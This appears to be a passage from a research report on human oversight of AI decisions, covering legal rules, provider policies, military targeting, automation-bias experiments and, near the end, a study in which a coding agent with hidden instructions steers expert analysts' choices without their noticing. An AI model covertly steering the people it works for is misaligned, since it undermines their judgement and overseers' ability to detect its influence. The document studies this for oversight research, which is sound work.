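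The word "separately" matters because a second checker who just follows the first catches no additional errors. Suppose each checker spots 60% of false matches. Together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their mistakes are independent, but 40% if the second follows the first. The article also makes a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person rule doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

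None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, originally due on 2 August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

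SB 947 is more specific about the reviewer's task, but it leaves a gap. The reviewer must corroborate the decision and may do so with personnel files, work samples, peer reviews or witness interviews, but may instead use the data that produced the system's output. Suppose a warehouse system flags a packer for low output in a week when the conveyor kept breaking down. A manager could check the same figures on the dashboard and confirm the dismissal. The figures are accurate, but they don't show why the packer was slow, which the manager could quickly learn by asking the packer.

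An earlier version of the bill would have dealt with this better. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it would have required "an independent investigation" by a human reviewer whenever the system's output assisted in the decision. The final law dropped that wording. Legislators also narrowed the bill's scope. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions protected "workers" and covered "deactivation", the term app companies use for cutting off a driver's account. The final version protects "employees" and covers discipline and termination, which probably makes it harder for drivers who are independent contractors to rely on it.

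After the decision, the employer has to tell the employee that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the system used. A dismissed packer, for example, could then notice that the data included a week when the conveyor was broken, though only after the dismissal.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described meaningful review in AI guidance written before the 2025 Act. It said reviewers should interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and take additional factors into account. By that standard, the manager who only rereads the dashboard hasn't done enough. The Canadian directive specifies who must decide but gives much less detail about how, and M-25-21 requires oversight "suitable" for the use without prescribing a method.

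### What authority the person must have

The AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This is the clearest description of a qualified reviewer in any of these laws. Authority matters because a reviewer who can't change the outcome can't protect anyone from the errors they find. The description doesn't mention time, but an overseer given twenty seconds per case could argue that "support" must include enough time to read the file, and a regulator would probably agree.

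SB 947 sets no qualifications for the reviewer, but the employer may not use an output for the decision if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer can't corroborate it. The employer could still dismiss the person on other evidence. The law also protects employees from retaliation for asserting their rights under it, but it has no separate protection for a manager who rejects the system's outputs more often than the employer would like.

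Supervisors may have the power to override an automated decision and never use it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post, describes a dispute over an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. Amazon's lawyer wrote in 2018 that its productivity system generated warnings and terminations automatically, "without input from supervisors". The company later denied that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. It dismissed roughly 300 of some 2,500 full-time workers there for inefficiency in about a year. The right to override shows that supervisors could have stopped those dismissals, but not whether they examined any of them. The blog post argues that California has now written that override into law. This slightly understates SB 947, which requires someone to corroborate the output before the employer can act, whereas an override lets a dismissal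 proceed if the supervisor does nothing.

Uber drivers took a similar dispute to court after the company deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud that its software had helped to detect. Uber argued that employees on a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, and a Dutch court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision. The court therefore held that the deactivations were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and that the drivers had a right to information about how Uber had reached them.

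Uber claimed that a human had made the decision, and it had to support that claim. The appeal judges didn't need to prove that Uber's staff had ignored the files. An organisation in the same position would need to show who reviewed the case, what they knew, what they looked at and whether they could have decided differently. A log showing that someone clicked "approve" covers only who reviewed the case.

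| Rule | When it applies | Trigger | What the person must do | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for regulated products | High-risk use | Monitor and interpret; two people confirm biometric matches, with exceptions | Override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Now | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Intervene and hear the person's objection | Enough to make involvement more than symbolic |
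| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Since February 2026 | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Intervene on request | Authority and competence to depart from the output, under the guidance |
| California SB 947 | From July 2027 | Employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output | A negative finding bars use of the output |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Since January 2026; fines deferred | High-impact AI | Manage and supervise | Not set out in detail |
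| Canada's directive | Now, for federal departments | Impact level | Make the final decision at the two higher levels | Final decision |
| US M-25-21 | Now, for federal agencies | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Oversight suitable for the use | Intervention and accountability |

### What AI companies require of their customers

A business that uses a language model also has to follow the supplier's terms. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 lists high-risk areas that include law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing. When a customer uses the model in these areas for advice or decisions that directly affect individuals, a qualified professional in the field must review the output before it becomes final. The customer must also disclose that it uses AI. These requirements apply to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

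OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". Its list of sensitive areas is longer and includes essential government services, migration and law enforcement, so the policy would cover the hypothetical benefits agency. It separately bars tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

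Anthropic's policy is stricter about who the reviewer is, and OpenAI's covers more kinds of decision. Neither policy explains what a review has to include. A doctor who skims an AI-written treatment plan for ten seconds is still a qualified professional, and either company would find it hard to learn how long the doctor spent on it. The companies can cut off a customer that breaks their terms, but the patient isn't a party to the contract and usually can't enforce it. The companies can change these policies at any time, so a customer should check the wording again when it renews a contract or starts a new use.

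### Human control of weapons

Governments have agreed on much less about the use of force. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China, in its own account, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Being "involved" could mean approving each target or only setting general rules for a system that picks its own, and neither government has said which it means.

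The same month, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write the text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a route to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

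A promise of human involvement may not guarantee careful review. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many people could have been checking targets in parallel. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

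The cause is still disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

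If the target file was out of date, a human who checked the AI's output only against that file could have approved the strike in good faith. To avoid that error, the reviewer would have needed newer information about the building and enough time to look at it. A rule that only requires a human to make the final decision doesn't ensure that the reviewer has either.

### Do these rules make flawed systems look acceptable?

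Green thinks that many oversight rules make things worse by giving governments false confidence to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing them. In his 2021 paper on government algorithms, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and correcting for it. Even so, a benefits agency with such a policy can point to the caseworker who signs each letter instead of having to defend a system with a high error rate.

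He proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show with evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the proposal and reject it.

The best reply to Green is that people can enforce a legal duty. Uber's drivers won because the law distinguished real human involvement from symbolic involvement, and the company couldn't show that its human involvement was real. Without Article 22, Uber could have used the same software and the drivers would have had a weaker claim to an explanation. Well-drafted rules also don't rely on human review alone. Article 14 of the AI Act describes oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and data quality. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact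 AI before deployment and assess its impact.

The strength of this reply depends on enforcement, which is weak in SB 947. Earlier versions of the bill would have let workers sue for damages, but the final one leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a penalty of $500 per violation. An employer that rubber-stamped 300 dismissals would owe $150,000 if each counted as one violation, which a large company could treat as a running cost. A prosecutor could also seek an injunction and punitive damages, so the total might be much higher. The California Chamber of Commerce took the bill seriously enough to oppose it over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

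Green's proposal complements enforceable rights. A driver's lawsuit can expose symbolic review, but only after the driver has lost the account, and most people in that position never sue. Requiring evidence in advance would protect them too. Neither Article 14 nor SB 947 explicitly requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch before relying on those reviewers.

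## Why reviewers miss errors in AI output

A reviewer with enough time, full authority and the whole file can still approve an obvious mistake. Psychologists studied this problem in simulated cockpits long before language models existed, and distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite better information that contradicts it.

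A caseworker at the invented benefits agency makes an error of omission if the draft doesn't mention that a payslip is missing and she doesn't notice either. She makes an error of commission if she approves a draft that counts a lodger's rent as income, although the file shows that the lodger moved out. (Writers on legal drafting use the same two terms for mistakes in the draft itself.)

### The flight experiments

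The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues published the founding experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced each event and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

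The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of those six, while students without it missed 3%. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it 65% of the time, and only one student never followed it.

The students relied on the aid even though they thought it announced only about 81% of events. It actually announced 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain their reliance well. Warning reviewers that an AI makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them check it.

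The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for students without it, because it helped them so much with routine events. Similarly, a benefits agency's letters might become more accurate after it introduces AI drafts, even as its caseworkers get worse at noticing errors in the drafts.

Professional pilots made similar errors. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes a simulation in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, despite a reminder beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. An agency that asks its caseworkers how they check letters could likewise get sincere but misleading answers.

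### Attention and effort

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, brought together research on complacency and automation bias, which psychologists had mostly treated as separate problems, and explained both in terms of attention. People became complacent when they had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick needed constant attention, so the gauges were the obvious task to leave to the aid.

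If AI drafts are right 96% of the time, a caseworker who also has to answer the phone and help a claimant at the desk has good reason to check the drafts last. But the caseworker is then likely to have less attention left for catching the errors they do contain.

People also correct fewer errors when correcting them takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A caseworker who can approve a letter with one click but must fill in a form to change it will probably approve some letters that she suspects are wrong.

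The evidence is mixed on how time pressure affects reviewers who have enough time for a check but are hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, concludes that the effect on automation bias may depend on the task. The difficulty of the check may matter more than time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently.

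### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees, even if it has no authority. Requarth (2026) gives two examples in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*. German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence gave longer sentences when the roll was higher. A manipulated list price swayed experienced estate agents as strongly as it swayed students. The students admitted the price's influence, while the agents mostly denied it.

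A reviewer who starts from a draft could therefore stay too close to it without trusting AI at all. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers that helps separate this effect from trust in AI. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system.

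When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, while those who thought it came from an AI were about 1.6 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the error was 22% larger with the AI label. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no clear difference.

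The AI label therefore mattered only for harsh marks, and its effect was small compared with how far all the teachers were from the fair mark. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been three points off. The average teacher was 1.4 to 1.9 points off, even when the mark came from a colleague and the list of correct answers was on the screen. Anchoring probably explains much of this error, but no group marked the work without a suggestion, so some teachers may have had their own ideas about what the pupil deserved.

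Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers kept harsh AI marks more often because strictness makes an AI look competent. This explanation is tentative because the researchers asked about competence after the teachers had chosen a mark, and the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations. If the pattern carries over to benefits decisions, a caseworker would be more likely to let a wrongful refusal through when an AI drafted it.

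### Fluent wording

Clumsy writing used to be a useful warning that the author hadn't understood the case. A language model's output is just as fluent when it gets the rules wrong, and a reviewer may take that fluency as a sign of accuracy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists fluency among the features of language models that could make automation bias worse.

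It is plausible that reviewers miss more errors when the prose is polished, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly. A good test would give reviewers the same wrong facts in polished and in awkward prose, then compare how many errors they caught.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People who search for something rare often fail to see it when it appears. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets the volunteers missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, according to the same paper.

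Extremely rare targets are even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

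Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Patrick Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, says that rarity typically reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. This suggests that people want stronger evidence before they report a target, and that they stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people's minds drift when there is seldom anything to find. If a caseworker misses errors because they demand stronger evidence, they will also wrongly change fewer correct letters, but mind wandering brings no such benefit.

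Reading a letter isn't the same as scanning an X-ray image of a suitcase, so these figures can't predict a caseworker's catch rate. But even if 4% of letters contain an error, each kind of error can be much rarer. A caseworker who reads 100 letters a day would see about four wrong ones. If one letter in 1,000 lists the wrong number of children, she would see that mistake only about once every two working weeks.

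### Doctors who received wrong advice

Researchers have tested doctors' reliance on language models by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

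Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included some errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so if the other cases were unaffected, the loss on cases with errors was about 28 points.

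This shows that training didn't make the doctors immune to wrong advice, but not that they would have done better without AI. The comparison group had good advice, which may have raised its score. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

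The problem persisted with a newer model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw a reliability rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, so the doctors without ratings had evidently left some avoidable mistakes uncorrected.

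Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
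|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some researchers have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had an incentive to finish quickly and no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all used experts on tasks from their own field. Results from online participants may therefore exaggerate how often conscientious professionals defer, although the doctors in Pakistan and Dratsch's radiologists were professionals too.

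Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison can't show whether they would have noticed an incorrect assessment.

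### Reviewers who trust the AI too little

Experts also disregard good advice. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with the researcher Alex Moehring, describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool to read chest X-rays. The tool alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, so most would have improved by copying it. On average, though, access to the tool didn't make them more accurate.

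The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the tool when its prediction was confident, especially that nothing was wrong, but when its prediction was uncertain, they did worse than they would have without it. Moehring found that they gave the tool's assessment too little weight and treated it as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they were looking at.

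An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 20% of similar patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a faint shadow on the X-ray triples those odds to 3 to 4, a chance of 43%. The AI reports a raised risk based on the same shadow. If the radiologist counts this report as new evidence and triples the odds again, they become 9 to 4, a chance of 69%, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

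Fact-checkers in Moehring's other experiment underused the AI for a different reason. They sometimes overrode it even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. When the AI was very confident, they were less accurate than the AI alone.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from a 2024 trial of a language model with 50 doctors. Doctors who could use the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Tool to Teammate* mentions a possible explanation, that the doctors lacked skill in prompting the model. If so, many of them may never have seen the good answers they seemed to reject. A caseworker with a finished draft on the screen doesn't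 have that problem, so the trial in Pakistan, where recommendations were ready to read, is probably a better guide to review.

Reviewers sometimes reject correct output because they are wrong themselves. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics for which experts had supplied solutions. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the AI had been right in all of those cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. A reviewer who relied on the original solutions and could correct the output would have replaced right answers with wrong ones and recorded each change as a caught error.

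*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Experts re-examined 98 questions, all from one set of physics problems, on which a model's answers had been rejected. They attributed 86 of the rejections to faulty questions or reference answers, four to the grading, and only eight to the model. By contrast, the radiologists in the World Economic Forum's example were usually right when they overruled their tool, so how reliable a rejection is depends on what the reviewer knows.

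### Do people and AI do better together?

Pooling many experiments gives a better idea of how these opposite mistakes add up. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. In October 2026 they published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that added 420 newer papers on generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Both analyses measure differences in standard deviations, written g.

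| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone.

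Automation bias can't explain the second row in cases where the AI is better than the reviewer. A reviewer who accepted everything would match the AI exactly, errors included, and can do worse only by spoiling more correct outputs than the wrong ones they fix. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarises the 2024 results in more detail, reports that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, but beat both when people were better. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from people failing to use a better AI well.

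Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages don't reliably predict what any particular agency will see. The 2026 comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. Many experiments gave people advice while they worked, which is different from asking them to approve a finished draft.

Some combinations of a person and an AI perform better than either alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), a study of 667 users, people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and no user had a clear expected loss from using it. However, GPT-4o is now an old model, and people may add less to a stronger one.

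### How a better model can make review worse

At the benefits agency, 4% of drafts were wrong. The caseworker caught 60% of those and introduced errors into 0.5% of the correct drafts. Suppose the agency buys a better model. Errors become rarer, the remaining ones are probably harder to spot, and the caseworker has more reason to trust the drafts, all of which could lower her catch rate. The table shows the results for 10,000 letters with and without that drop.

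| Error rate (p) | Catch rate (d) | Errors missed | Letters spoiled | Wrong letters sent | Wrong with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% | 160 | 48 | 208 | 400 |
| 3% | 60% | 120 | about 49 | about 169 | 300 |
| 3% | 30% | 210 | about 49 | about 259 | 300 |
| 1% | 60% | 40 | about 50 | about 90 | 100 |
| 1% | 20% | 80 | about 50 | about 130 | 100 |

In the third row, the better model leaves claimants worse off. The AI makes 100 fewer errors, but the caseworker misses 50 more, so the agency sends about 259 wrong letters instead of 208. At a 3% error rate, claimants are worse off whenever the catch rate falls below about 47%. A fall from 60% to 30% would be surprising if errors only became slightly rarer, but it is more plausible if managers also tell staff that the new model is excellent and double their workload.

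In the last row, claimants are better off than with the old model, but they would be better off still without the review, because the caseworker fixes 20 letters and spoils about 50.

That result depends on her continuing to spoil 0.5% of correct letters. The research on rare targets suggests that false alarms may fall too. If she spoiled only 0.1%, she would introduce about ten errors while fixing 20, and review would again do slightly more good than harm.

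### When reviewers rely too much or too little

Reviewers are most likely to rely too much on AI output when they have no independent view of the case and checking takes far more effort than approving. Overreliance also becomes more likely when other work competes for their attention and the AI has been right for a long time. A caseworker who spends all afternoon reading finished drafts about claimants she has never met works under nearly all of these conditions.

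Reviewers are more likely to rely too little on the AI when they form their own opinion first and overrate it, as the fact-checkers did, or when the AI is more accurate than they are. One person can make both mistakes in a day. The caseworker might approve fifty routine letters with barely a glance, then overrule a correct one about self-employment because she considers herself the office expert.

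Telling the reviewer to be more sceptical of everything could therefore backfire. Suppose the AI gets 100 of 10,000 letters wrong, and the warning raises the share of these errors she catches from 20% to 40%. She fixes 20 more letters. But if the warning also raises the share of correct letters she spoils from 0.5% to 0.8%, she spoils about 30 more.

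## When experts review judgement calls that have no single right answer

The pilots, doctors and teachers in these experiments did tasks with right answers, so researchers could count their mistakes. This doesn't work for judgement calls with more than one defensible answer. Suppose an AI draft excuses a claimant's missed deadline and the caseworker changes the decision to a refusal. If both decisions are defensible, the draft contained no error for her to catch, so the catch rate, d, would be zero divided by zero. She hasn't made a correct letter wrong either, so her change doesn't count towards f. The formula gives the same result whether she considered the claimant's reasons carefully or never read them.

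Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin pointed out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) that the standard approach to overreliance assumes a known right answer. Without one, researchers can still measure how much an AI influences people by randomly choosing which option the AI favours. They then compare how often people pick option A when the AI favours A and when it favours B. If people rely entirely on their own judgement, the two rates should be about equal.

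### The decisions experts expect to keep

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that experts who hand work to an AI are usually assumed to keep the judgement calls for themselves. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, they said they delegated work that was easy to check and kept strategy and design decisions that called for "taste". That division is sensible because nobody can check a judgement call against a right answer, and in public decisions there is also a case for leaving value choices to accountable people. But many of the employees said the boundary kept changing. In six months, designing and planning code had grown from 1% to 10% of their use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

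Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, argues that a researcher who delegates a data analysis needs to understand which methods the AI used. But a researcher could understand a method without having chosen it.

### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

Herdagdelen and colleagues tested who really makes such choices. They recruited 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each spent about an hour analysing synthetic data about a fictional farming cooperative, while Claude Code wrote and ran the code. About 40% of the cooperative's members had joined a voluntary advisory service, and the board had to decide whether to roll it out or discontinue it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but hadn't said how to measure productivity, according to a Chinese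 news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

The analysts had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation. Turner (2026) reproduces the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For each analyst, separate coin flips decided which option the agent would favour on each choice and on the recommendation. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. The agent had hidden instructions to raise its preference at the relevant point and make the strongest honest case for it. It was not to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could back down if the evidence clearly went against its preference.

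| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally | By production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that didn't | Direct comparison, with statistical adjustment | 82% |
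| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All members | 81% |

Overall, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval, 60 to 83). The two figures are consistent, because if the agent determined 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% on their own, they would match the agent by chance on half of that 28%, which adds 14 points and brings the total to 86%.

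In 38 cases, an analyst had already taken a side before the agent gave its view. These analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. The paper reports an effect of 53 percentage points. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for the other option on two choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a one-line reply.

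The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured a roll-out, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it didn't. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They also tested whether the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but that 23-point effect wasn't significant either (p = 0.110).

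By then, however, the earlier choices had largely determined the recommendation. Suppose the advisory service raises yield per hectare by 5%, but yield per dollar of costs by only 2%, because farms that follow the advice spend more. An analyst who uses the first measure will recommend a roll-out and one who uses the second will recommend stopping, even if both calculate correctly. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviewed only the final report would find sound calculations and a conclusion that followed from them.

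Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without access to the conversation. Of the 50, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, while 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts' confidence did not show whether they had deferred to the agent. Those who followed it on all four choices rated their confidence in their conclusions at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for the others.

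The 15% figure may understate how many analysts knew that the idea came from the agent. The survey asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and most people answer that kind of question with a reason, without adding where they heard it. Still, their written explanations would have given a manager little sign of the agent's influence.

### How far the result carries over

An agent not told to take a side would probably argue less persistently, so 86% may be too high for ordinary use. But ordinary agents have preferences too. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that without assigned preferences, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. This kind of influence is harder to detect in everyday work, where no coin flip decides which options the agent argues for.

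The trial used a single task. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A career specialist in crop yields might have resisted the AI's influence more often. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

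Expertise seemed to help in another small study, which used a different kind of task. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals doing a company's data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more work completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to scrutinise the agent's work. Experts can recognise an invalid solution, but their knowledge gives them no obvious reason to object when both options are valid.

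Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had begun. Researchers register plans in advance so that they can't pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The late registration is a minor concern for an effect of 72 points, but a stronger reason for caution about the borderline effects.

### The analysts who worked without AI

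Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who had the agent. Reviewers who assessed the work blind found serious flaws in the methods or code of six of these 11 analysts and three of the 50 who had the agent.

This comparison wasn't randomised. 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI, and the coin flips determined only what the agent favoured. People who turn down an AI agent may differ in skill or in how they work. If the groups were otherwise alike and the AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 tries.

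Even so, the result is a reason not to remove the agent. A serious flaw in the code is an error in the ordinary sense, and the agent probably helped people avoid such errors. An organisation that tracked only errors would record a large improvement, perhaps correctly, but might never notice that the agent had also decided what "productivity" meant.

### Did the analysts lose their judgement, or were they persuaded?

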